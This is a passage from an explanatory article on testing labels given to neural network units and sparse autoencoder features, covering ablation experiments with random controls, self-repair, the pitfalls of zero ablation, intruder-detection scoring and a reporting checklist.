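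Bau and colleagues also found that units important to more classes tend to have a higher IoU. Breaking this result down by concept size would help interpret it, because large, common things such as trees appear in many scenes and are also easier to match on a coarse grid.

Image generators allow a more direct test. In a network that generates images of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". The area of trees in the images fell by 53.3%, while other objects, such as buildings, stayed the same.

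Newer studies compare the effect of removing the chosen units with the effect of removing others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed nine features from a language model, and accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing class-specific neurons from an audio model had a clearer effect on the intended classes than removing random neurons.

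Autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activity imperfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that replacing the activity with an edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with the reconstruction error. The study with nine features avoided this by adding the error back.

A small effect from removing a unit is hard to interpret, because other units may serve the same function. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing a GPT-2 feature for a particular name weakened the model's preference for that name and had almost no effect on other prompts. But the model was still right on 98% of prompts after fifteen such features were removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features one at a time, which changed no predictions. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends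 removing a whole direction from the layer's activity, which affects every unit that carries the feature.

Later parts of a network can also compensate for a removed unit, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these parts already oppose the unit in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to the damage. Removing the unit therefore also removes the signal they were opposing. In four language models judging whether statements are true, 68 of 81 later directions responded roughly in proportion to the signal from one or two key neurons, and 52 of the 68 opposed it.

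Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. But some had no effect on the intact model's answers and others pushed against the correct answer, so a sensible label doesn't establish what a direction does.

They also show that setting a unit to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The neutral value is 5, and zero is five times as far from neutral as 4 is, so zeroing the neuron would send a very strong "false" signal. The problem is smaller for units that are usually inactive, since zero is close to their normal state.

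*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that even a well-designed experiment that removes class-selective units can show only whether a trained network relies on them, not whether it needed to learn them.

### Testing the unit without a label

A low score can mean the label is bad or the unit has no simple meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate the two with a test called intruder detection. A person or language model sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and tries to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

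Paulo and Belrose took the human version of the test themselves, on 105 features from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% on texts from the top tenth of a feature's activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Most features had only 10 to 20 trials, so the score for any single feature is rough.

If a feature scores well on this test but its label scores badly, the label is probably the problem. If both scores are low, a better label may not exist. The test can't show that a label is correct, and it is poor at finding a concept's boundaries. For a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't", the intruder will usually be about something else, so the test is as easy as it would be for a feature active on every "stop".

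The four active texts also come from the same tenth of the activation range, so a feature could pass even if its meaning changed with activation strength. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a version in which all five texts activate the feature, one of them at a different strength. A language model found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time, which suggests that many features are not simple yes/no detectors of one concept.

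They also tested a score that takes less compute, which measures whether texts that activate a feature resemble each other according to a small embedding model. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. But the correlation was 0.42 before they trained the embedding model on features that already had high fuzzing and detection scores, so the new score's agreement with fuzzing is not independent evidence.

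Scores that need no label are not interchangeable, either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores for image autoencoders, including sparsity and the similarity among the images that activate a feature most. The scores did not correlate with one another or with a score based on written explanations.

### What to report with a label

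A short record lets readers repeat most of these checks. The right-hand column describes the invented unit from the "grey" and "lamp" example.

| Entry | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Network, layer, unit number and any pooling | Invented unit, no pooling |
| Threshold | The rule and the resulting activation rate | Top 0.5% of activations |
| Inputs | Dataset, number of inputs and how researchers chose them | 1,000,000 locations, all scored |
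| Score | The label's score, with both shares | "Grey": IoU 0.0055, explained share 0.44, detected share 0.0055 |
| Chance level | The average for an unrelated concept of the same size, and the best score in shuffled data | Average IoU 0.0050; shuffles not yet run |
| Runner-up | The next concept's score, and the winner under a second score | "Lamp": IoU 0.0046, but first on correlation |
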